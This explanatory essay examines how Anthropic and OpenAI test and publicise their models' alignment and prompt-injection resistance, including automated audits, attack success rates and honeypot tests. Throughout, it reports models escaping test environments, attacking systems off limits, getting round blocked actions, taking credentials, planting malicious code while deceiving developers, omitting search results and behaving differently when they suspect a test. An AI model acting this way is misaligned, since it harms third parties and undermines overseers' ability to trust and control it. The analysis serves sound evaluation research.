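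According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models, including on safety prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong said such testing was standard in the industry. She called Anthropic's decision to revoke access disappointing, since the company could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic's spokesperson Christopher Nulty said Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

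The withdrawal came too late to affect the joint exercise, but it exposed a difficulty with Anthropic's promise. A developer that sees how Claude handles questions about self-harm can use the results to assess Claude, to improve its own model, or both. The prompts are the same either way, so the company granting access has to trust what the tester says the results are for.

### The attempt at a second agreement

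After the 2025 exercise, both companies said they planned to extend joint testing to bias and mental health, and hoped Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do something similar. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped joint testing would become a "regular practice", but Bowman and colleagues expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because of the work of organizing it. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers, which Anthropic later did with Petri, an open-source auditing tool.

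The companies do not appear to have published a second round of results, although they came close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's September 21, 2026 report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. SBS's Korean summary, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, adds that lawyers had worked on a binding contract earlier in the year and that both companies declined to comment. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*.

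Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a podcast's statement that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. AzerNEWS, citing the original report, says only that it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. In one of those incidents, a model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

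Nobody has established what the obstacles were, but commentators have suggested several. Ehsan, writing for investors, points to trade secrets and to distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. These seem weak explanations for this deal, because any paying customer can already query a commercial model, and the ban on keeping data would have reduced the risk further. But a tester that must delete the answers can't recheck them later, and OpenAI found the grading errors in 2025 by rereading Claude's answers.

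Liability is a more serious obstacle. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that rival laboratories review each other's models before release, and said a company that ignored a competitor's warning would face "enormous" liability. Musk saw this as a reason the reviews would work. Ehsan argues that it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to refuse them, since the company can avoid receiving a written warning by never asking for a review. The proposed deal would have reduced this risk by covering only models already on sale, but then no finding could have influenced the decision to release a model.

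Competition law may have been another concern. SBS reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that cooperation between leading companies could violate it. SBS also reports that subscribers filed an antitrust suit in September after several AI leaders supported slowing development. That suit was not about safety testing, and the companies had carried out the 2025 exercise without a special exemption.

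In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). His statement doesn't establish that the companies were testing one another's models.

Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both favor giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. They could examine a model before its release, which the proposed deal would not have allowed, and would have no competing product to promote. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. A competitor the size of OpenAI or Anthropic depends much less than these evaluators do on the goodwill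 of the company it is testing.

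## Anthropic's claims that Claude is better aligned and harder to trick than rivals

In November 2025, three months after the joint reports, Anthropic again evaluated its own model against its rivals'. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, made two comparative safety claims. It called Opus 4.5 the most robustly aligned model Anthropic had released and, "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". (Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time.) It also claimed that Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better than any competing frontier model.

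Anthropic hedged its claim about alignment but not its claim about prompt injection, and the evidence for the two differs. Prompt injection has an obvious measure, the share of attacks that succeed. Alignment covers behavior ranging from flattery to sabotage, so testers must decide which situations to try and what counts as bad behavior in each.

### How one model audits another

Anthropic's largest source of evidence on alignment is an automated audit like the one it ran on OpenAI's models. In October 2025, Anthropic released a public version of its audit software, called Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions).

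An audit starts with a seed instruction, a researcher's short description of a scenario for the auditor, which is itself a language model. The instruction might say to give the tested model a routine office job, such as summarizing documents, and to hide evidence of the employer's wrongdoing deep in the files. The auditor plans how to set this up, writes the system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools such as an email account. If the tested model sends an email, the auditor makes up the result, and no real message goes out. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach.

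When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. Petri averages these scores over all the scenarios, and lower averages are better. Researchers then read the most worrying transcripts. As in the joint exercise, the averages are useful only for comparing models tested on the same scenarios.

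When Anthropic released Petri, it ran 111 scenarios on 14 models, although its chart shows only 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behavior, slightly below GPT-5. On the chart, these two and GPT-5 mini are all near 0.15, while GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two Gemini 2.5 models are between 0.42 and 0.44.

With only 111 scenarios, small gaps between models could be due to chance. If a model's scores vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average has a standard error of 0.2/√111, or about 0.019, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.027. The gap of 0.27 between Sonnet 4.5 and the weakest models would then be ten standard errors, but a lead of 0.02 over GPT-5 would be less than one. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional".

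### The evidence for "best-aligned"

The larger of Anthropic's two audits of Opus 4.5 compared it with earlier Claude models, using about 1,800 investigations per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and judge, and Opus 4.5's score for misaligned behavior was more than 60% lower than Claude Opus 4.1's. Anthropic describes these tests as "in many ways specific to Claude models", so they can't support a claim about other developers' models.

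The comparison with rivals used an unfinished update of Petri, with 362 investigations per model. Opus 4.5 led on the safety measures, and the only models that came close were two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. As with Llama 4, the tested version was not the released one. Anthropic disclosed this beside the results, and said it expected the final model to do slightly better on some alignment measures and to suspect slightly more often that it was being tested.

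In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside reader of the system card, agreed with Anthropic's assessment, "especially for practical purposes right now". He also pointed out that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described several safety tests without giving the results. Anthropic therefore could not have based its claim on its rivals' own reports.

### Scenarios and judges from the same company

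The most obvious objection is that Anthropic wrote the scenarios. Anthropic had acknowledged in its report on the joint exercise with OpenAI that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team can explore them all.

This freedom can favor a developer even when it is trying to be fair. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of all situations. One developer tests its model on its own scenarios and fixes half of the faults it finds. In those scenarios its model now misbehaves 5% of the time and the rival 10%, although the two may still be equally bad everywhere else.

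Anthropic limits this effect by keeping training and testing apart. It says it never trained Opus 4.5 on "honeypots", which are scenarios designed to offer a chance to do something seriously wrong. That rules out the crudest form of the problem. But Anthropic decides both which faults to test for and which to fix, so it will neither test for nor fix a fault that nobody there has thought of.

Publishing the code is a better answer, because a competitor that suspects biased selection can write its own scenarios and run them on Claude. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used an early version of Petri to build its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. But any developer can now train a model on the public scenarios, so a good score on them will become weaker evidence over time.

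A second objection is that a Claude judge may favor Claude. Anthropic's system card cites *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues. Anthropic tested for this bias by asking Claude models to choose the best AI model from a set of benchmark scores, or the best of several poems. The options were labeled with the models' real names in some runs and with code names in others. Opus 4.5 showed less preference for itself than other recent Claude models, and when choosing by benchmark scores it leaned against itself.

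Anthropic later ran a test closer to a judge's actual work, in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. According to *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favored Claude by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. These results are reassuring about favoritism toward a name, but they are weaker evidence on whether a judge prefers an unlabeled answer because it resembles what the judge would have written.

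A judge model can also reflect its developer's views. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that when the evaluators come mostly from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Reasonable people could disagree about whistleblowing, for example. In some Petri scenarios, models reported their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current models, partly because they misjudge situations. Some reported a fictional company for dumping clean water into the ocean. A developer that wanted its models to report crimes would score the same transcripts differently.

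To compare Claude with rival models, Anthropic averaged the scores of judges from three companies (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5). If the Claude judge scored Claude 0.06 too low, the average would be only 0.02 too low, and a similar bias in the GPT-5 judge would help OpenAI's models by the same amount. Developers without a judge on the panel, such as xAI, would not benefit in this way. Using several judges also doesn't correct any bias in the choice of scenarios, since all three read the same transcripts.

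### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, which also came up in the joint exercise, is harder to fix. In the comparison with rivals, Opus 4.5 clearly speculated about being tested in fewer than 5% of transcripts, somewhat more often than other developers' models. Petri's scores run from 0 to 1, so even if all of those transcripts concealed the worst possible behavior, the model's average would rise by at most 0.05. That is far too little to close a gap like the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in October, but it could reverse a slight lead. The calculation also leaves out any suspicions that Opus 4.5 did not state.

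Anthropic's researchers examined Opus 4.5's internal activity for test awareness that it didn't state. They compared its activity on prompts that described an evaluation with its activity on prompts that did not, and took the difference as a pattern representing test awareness. When they repeated the audit while suppressing this pattern and others like it, misaligned behavior increased modestly. Suppressing random patterns also increased it, though by less, so part of the effect probably came from interfering with the model's activity rather than from reducing test awareness. Anthropic concluded that with much less test awareness, Opus 4.5 would score only slightly worse, and still substantially better than Opus 4.1.

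This is useful evidence for comparing two Claude models, but the method requires access to a model's internals, so Anthropic can't apply it to GPT-5 or Gemini. When Anthropic compares Claude with these rivals, it can estimate the effect of suspicion only for Claude.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) describes an attempt to make the tests more realistic for every model. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's messages and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. Researchers also revised the scenarios, adding background detail and placing opportunities for bad behavior later in the conversation. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated suspicion of being tested by a median of 47%.

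Most models misbehaved about as often as before, which suggests that their stated suspicions of being tested had not been hiding much misbehavior. But Anthropic had adjusted the tests until models stopped mentioning these suspicions, and it had no concrete evidence of how much unspoken suspicion remained. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the transcripts suggested that some had overlooked the less obvious opportunities to act.

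Petri 2.0 also has 70 new scenarios, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each one twice per model, once with a Claude auditor and once with an OpenAI auditor, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 had the strongest results, performing "similarly well". OpenAI's models were the least likely to take major actions that nobody had requested, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models with reasoning switched off, so Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 may not perform similarly for customers who switch it on.

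Two months after the launch, Anthropic's own tool, Petri, no longer showed Claude ahead of every rival. This doesn't refute the November claim, because GPT-5.2 came out after Opus 4.5. Anthropic published the result even though Claude had lost its lead, which gives readers a reason to trust Petri.

### The prompt injection benchmark

Training a model to resist prompt injection may affect its honesty. During an audit, an unfinished version of Opus 4.5 searched the web for news about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The auditor supplied invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model left them out and gave the user a false summary of the search results. Anthropic found two such omissions, which it thinks were probably a side effect of training the model to ignore suspicious material from its tools. It found no sign of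 a broader tendency to mislead.

For the claim about prompt injection, Anthropic relied on the security company Gray Swan, which built the benchmark and measured the success rates. Gray Swan runs an arena where thousands of expert testers try to break frontier models. From their attacks it chose a set that had worked on several models. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the figures from Anthropic's launch chart, which show how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

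| Model, with reasoning on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate in every column, so the claim holds on this benchmark. Willison was more struck by how high its rates still were, with one attack in 20 succeeding at the first attempt and one attacker in three succeeding within ten. He argued that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will eventually trick the model. Anthropic similarly wrote in the system card that the results showed progress but not a solution.

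The size of the lead depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5.1's rate is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 for one attempt, 1.7 times for ten, and 1.4 times for 100.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Anthropic had retired this benchmark by the time it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Anthropic and other developers built with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks meant to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

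Anthropic reports that a single attack on Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeds 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic describes as ten times the rate for Opus 5.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and one attempt's result has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

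$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For Opus 5 this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, which is higher than the reported 2.0%. Rounding can't account for the difference. Even if the true single-attempt rate were 0.15%, the lowest figure that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%. The discrepancy is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | 1 attempt, reported | 15 attempts, reported | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
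| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 27 of the 28 scenarios are safe, and each attempt on the remaining one succeeds 5.6% of the time. The average single-attempt rate is then 5.6%/28, or 0.2%. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker breaks the weak one 58% of the time, so the average rises to 58%/28, or 2.1%. The formula overestimates the risk because it treats every scenario as slightly weak, when most successes come from a few very weak scenarios and many are repeat successes against the same one.

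Another test in the same system card shows this pattern directly. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks as it goes, made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With reasoning on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario. The same number of successes spread at random would have fallen in about nine scenarios.

A comparison such as "ten times" is incomplete without the number of attempts. On a single attempt, attacks succeed about 15 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5 (3.1% versus 0.2%), although rounding means the true ratio could be anywhere from 12 to 21. If attempts were independent, the ratio would fall to about 5 after 100 attempts and almost to 1 after 1,000, because a patient attacker would eventually succeed against either model. If instead Opus 5 were vulnerable in only one scenario in 28, its rate could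 never exceed 3.6%, and the ratio might grow with more attempts. The published figures stop at 15 attempts, so they can't show which is true.

The number of attempts relevant to a customer depends on the agent's job. An agent that reads a few internal documents a day gives an attacker few chances, while one that reads email from strangers may give hundreds.

### How secure the lead is

Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards, but it tested competitors through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would improve the competitors' scores, so this difference could only have reduced Claude's lead. The benchmark also favors Claude over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was one of the models testers attacked while developing the benchmark's attacks. Anthropic warns that Gemini's score isn't directly comparable for that reason.

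The precision of these results depends more on the small number of scenarios than on the large number of attacks. If the 28 scenarios are a sample of the jobs an agent might do, the standard error is up to 7.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 20.0% and up to 2.6 points for Opus 5's rate of 2.0%. The 18-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so Opus 5 is very probably the more resistant of the two on jobs like these. But the result is also compatible with a true rate of 5% for Opus 5, which would make GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% four times as high instead of ten. Claude Mythos 5's rate of 2.6% is far too close to Opus 5's to rank the two.

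Rankings also change from one test to another. In Anthropic's own test of browser use, professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. These are the results for three Claude models with reasoning on and no added safeguards:

| Model | 28-scenario benchmark, within 15 attempts | Browser test, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
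| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.9% |

Mythos 5 does almost as well as Opus 5 on the first test but eight times worse on the second, while Sonnet 5 goes from last place to first. Anthropic did not publish rivals' results on the browser test. If three models from one company can rank so differently on two tests, a lead over another company's model on one benchmark may not carry over to a different kind of work.

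Added safeguards made a bigger difference than the choice of model. When Anthropic switched on its strongest set, which checks both incoming material and outgoing actions, none of the attacks in the browser test succeeded against any of the three models. To compare products, a customer would need the attack success rate for competitors with their own safeguards on.

Of these tests, only the 28-scenario benchmark has results for rivals. It uses a fixed set of known attacks, and Anthropic warns that such sets can give "a false sense of security". In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quoted the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol but not the caveats about safeguards and Gemini. He thinks that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

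### From rivals to earlier Claude models

Anthropic still compares Claude with rivals on prompt injection, but it increasingly compares Claude's alignment with that of its own models. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. It described the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, both there and in the launch post.

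A month later, Anthropic called Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date", without mentioning other developers in that claim. The audit had grown to about 1,600 scenarios, and the named comparison models were Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Claude models filled every role, with two as auditors and Mythos 5 as the judge. Mythos 5 then reviewed a draft of the alignment chapter against Anthropic's internal discussions and found that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. But the audit did not use the panel of judges from three companies that had answered the objection about self-preference.

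The reported results for two later releases follow the same pattern. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested whether their shared model would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives the share of more than 1,800 scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

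| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These results show a large improvement across Anthropic's models, though the difference between the last two could easily be chance. They don't help a customer choose between Claude and a competitor. In September, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra ranked first in alignment.

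When Anthropic compares a new model with its own earlier ones, it can examine the internals of every model it tests. But it also presents its alignment risk assessment as a list of changes since the previous assessment. Mowshowitz worries that this will keep old arguments in use for too long, because each small change is easy to dismiss.

Evaluation awareness complicates even these comparisons. Opus 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested less often than its predecessors did, and Anthropic does not know why. The UK AI Security Institute showed Opus 5 pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and it correctly identified which was which 95% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.7. The institute said it therefore couldn't be confident that good results in its tests reflected the model's behavior in real use. Anthropic's researchers also found cases in which Opus 5's internal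 activity seemed to refer to a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned one.

Stated suspicion of being tested rose again with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to the highest level of any recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict, and that it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. A model that suspects tests more often has more opportunities to behave well for the tester's benefit, so some of the fall from 21% to 3.1% in the sandbox test could reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behavior.

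## OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is the world's most aligned model

OpenAI made four claims of different strength about GPT-6 Astra's alignment when it launched the model in September 2026. In the system card and a separate safety overview, OpenAI claims only that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. In the body of the launch post, OpenAI calls Astra "our most aligned model", which extends the comparison to all its earlier models. Alongside one test's results, it says that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes "than any other frontier models tested". In the post's opening line, it calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

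The strongest version of the claim, that Astra is the world's most aligned model, got the most exposure. It appears in the headline of *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, an announcement on OpenAI's forum, and OpenAI repeated it to business customers about a week after the launch. Sam Altman used a narrower version on television, calling Astra the company's "most aligned model ever", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic hedged a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.5 with "we suspect".

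### Three scores from rivals

The launch table has six rows on alignment. Lower is better in every row except the one for impossible hacking tasks.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended outcomes in computer use | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% | – |
| The same, with automatic review of actions | 1.8% | 4.3% | – | – | – | – |
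| Circumventing a blocked action | 0.00% | 0.29% | – | – | – | – |
| Attacking a planted target | 0.0% | 48.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Impossible hacking tasks | 100.0% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Misleading claims about its own capabilities | 4.2% | 12.2% | – | – | – | – |

Three of the 24 cells for rivals' scores contain a number, all for Anthropic's models on the same test. The table has no columns for xAI, Meta or any Chinese developer. Four rows compare Astra only with Sol. The row for impossible tasks has a score only for Astra. OpenAI doesn't define that score in the post, but it is presumably the share of runs in which Astra stayed within its authorized scope.

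The row on blocked actions concerns Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A second model reviews risky commands in Codex and can refuse them, and each test run begins just after a refusal. OpenAI reports in the system card that Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, and exploited a gap in the review system in 0.3%. Astra did neither. The launch table appears to count only the exploited gaps. A rate of 0.29% could be a single case in about 345 runs, which would be no evidence of a difference between the models. The 5% figure, which OpenAI left out of the table, is much better evidence of improvement.

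The planted target is a honeypot that OpenAI built after its agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The hack happened during tests built on ExploitGym, in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden "flag". For the honeypot, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked that infrastructure, while Sol did in 48.2% of runs according to the launch table, and in 55.4% at maximum effort according to the system card.

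The launch table omits a less flattering test that OpenAI describes in the system card. In this test, the model is doing office tasks when it meets a warning or an access error that it should respect. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. That is a big improvement, and most of these situations were low-stakes, but the 19% would have contrasted with the rows of zeros in the launch table.

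### The comparison with Claude

The claim that GPT-6 Astra is the world's most aligned model rests on the computer-use row. OpenAI describes the tasks as "adversarially selected to elicit misbehavior". In a similar test in the system card, the model works in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely. Bad outcomes include unauthorized purchases and leaks of private data.

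OpenAI ran all the models in one generic harness, built on the computer-use tools in its own API and Anthropic's. It removed two protections that its customers normally have: the automatic review of actions, and a policy on when the agent must stop and ask the user, for instance before buying something. Removing them was sensible, because leaving them in would have meant comparing OpenAI's whole product with Anthropic's bare model. The harness used no Google tools, which may explain the blank for Gemini.

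OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the match is imperfect. Codex has a more complex set-up, so the models may make errors at different rates there. The two companies' safeguards and computer tools still differ, and all Codex users get a version with confirmations.

Chance probably doesn't explain Astra's lead of 7.1 points over Fable 5.1. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, but a lead of that size would be statistically significant with about 85 independent runs per model. OpenAI reports a rate of 0.2% in a similar test, which implies at least 400 runs, so its tests of this kind seem to be large enough.

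The absence of Anthropic's product safeguards from OpenAI's test matters more. Automatic review cut Sol's rate by four fifths, from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. Astra's rate was therefore a ninth of Sol's without review and more than two fifths of it with review. If Anthropic's safeguards reduced Fable 5.1's 9.5% rate by the same proportion as Sol's, the result would be 1.9%, close to Astra's 1.8%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not test Claude with those safeguards on, but a customer comparing the two products needs the result of such a test.

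The confirmation policy had a similar effect in the system card's test. Sol's rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate for data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

OpenAI also doesn't say which models' misbehavior it used to select the tasks. If it chose tasks on which its older models had failed, the comparison with Sol is biased in Astra's favor. OpenAI makes this point about its jailbreak tests, saying the older models' lower scores are "expected" because the prompts were written to defeat them. The Claude models would not have that disadvantage, but like rivals' models in Anthropic's audits, they would be at a disadvantage because the company that chose the tests also chose what to train its own model for.

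The row therefore supports OpenAI's claim beside it that Astra had fewer bad outcomes than "any other frontier models tested". OpenAI tested four other models, one of which was its own.

### What the system card adds

The system card's alignment chapter compares Astra only with OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) said that OpenAI was comparing Astra with its own previous system rather than with rivals' latest models. That description fits the chapter but is slightly too strong for the launch as a whole, since the launch table includes three Claude scores.

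OpenAI says that it wrote the tests on blocked actions and warnings after Astra's training had ended, and that it chose the coding tasks in its deception test because they tempt a model to be dishonest. The text does not give the number of runs for any of these tests or for the honeypot, and it does not identify who or what judged the outcomes in the workplace test.

The chapter's best evidence comes from a much larger test. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its employees had given Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then read each model's written reasoning and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or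 above and Sol received 73.

A count of rare, independent events has a standard error of about its own square root, so the difference of 39 flags has a standard error of √(34 + 73), or about 10.3. The difference is nearly four standard errors, which is strong evidence that Astra does better than Sol by this monitor's standards. The flags also came from ordinary tasks rather than tests designed to tempt the models into misbehaving. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

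### What a score of zero supports

Zero is a memorable score, but it doesn't mean that the behavior never happens. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, its chance of getting through *n* independent runs without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

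Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs the true rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. The system card and its later appendices contain several zeros with a known number of trials:

| Result | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| No misaligned behavior in 151 tasks with misleading hints | 2.0% |
| No false labels in 20,000 control runs of a data-labeling test | 0.015% |
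| No level-4 flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.006% |

The number of honeypot runs has to be inferred. OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test later in September, and Astra again made no attempt on the planted target. Sol solved the assigned problem honestly in 0.3% of cases. It must have had at least 286 runs, because one success in fewer would round to a higher figure. If Astra also had 286 runs, its true rate of attacking the target on such problems could still be about 1%. Sol's rate was more than 50%, so the improvement is real for this kind of problem. But at a 1% rate, an agent that attempted 10,000 such problems could attack something off limits 100 times.

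The rule assumes that the runs are independent. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents powered by Astra, by sending each of 100 simulated agents 166 malicious emails among several hundred harmless ones. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If each attack counts as a separate trial, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.02%. But an agent that recognizes the first attack may be more likely to recognize the rest. If all the attacks in a run succeed or fail together, there are only 100 trials and the limit is 3%.

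A model can also get a cheating score of zero by giving up immediately. Astra solved the honeypot problems honestly in 1.3% of runs, and in nearly all the others it neither succeeded nor cheated. Astra probably wasn't just giving up, because it scored high on the ordinary version of the benchmark, but the problem would matter in a ranking that included weaker models.

Scores of zero are particularly unhelpful for ranking models. Neither Astra nor Sol received a level-4 flag, so that result can't rank one above the other. Astra also scored zero on the honeypot test, but OpenAI published no honeypot score for any Claude or Gemini model. If Fable 5.1 had scored zero too, it would be tied with Astra on that test.

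The upper limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. In a September 9 revision of the system card, OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and noted that the honeypot test used only two planted services.

### What happened in the UK institute's simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in a different setting and got a different result. Its test grew out of an accident in an earlier evaluation. AISI had given agents live internet access so that they could download tools while attacking a simulated network, and some agents acted against real systems outside it. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the rest involved another lab's models. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution, partly because its own design choices had contributed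 to it.

AISI recreated these conditions for Astra without a real network, using other language models to simulate every tool. Astra had a hard cybersecurity task, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went after targets outside its assignment. In some runs it tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project, or invented false identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after targets outside its assignment in 2 of 500 runs.

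The drop from 12% to 0.4% shows how much the rate depended on the wording. Astra mostly obeyed a clear prohibition but was less reliable at inferring one. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

On September 28, AISI published a comparison in which Astra carried out these unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 as the models Astra was compared with. AISI's finding contradicts even OpenAI's weakest claim, at least for one kind of behavior. Astra scored better than Sol on OpenAI's simulation of the summer's incidents but worse on AISI's.

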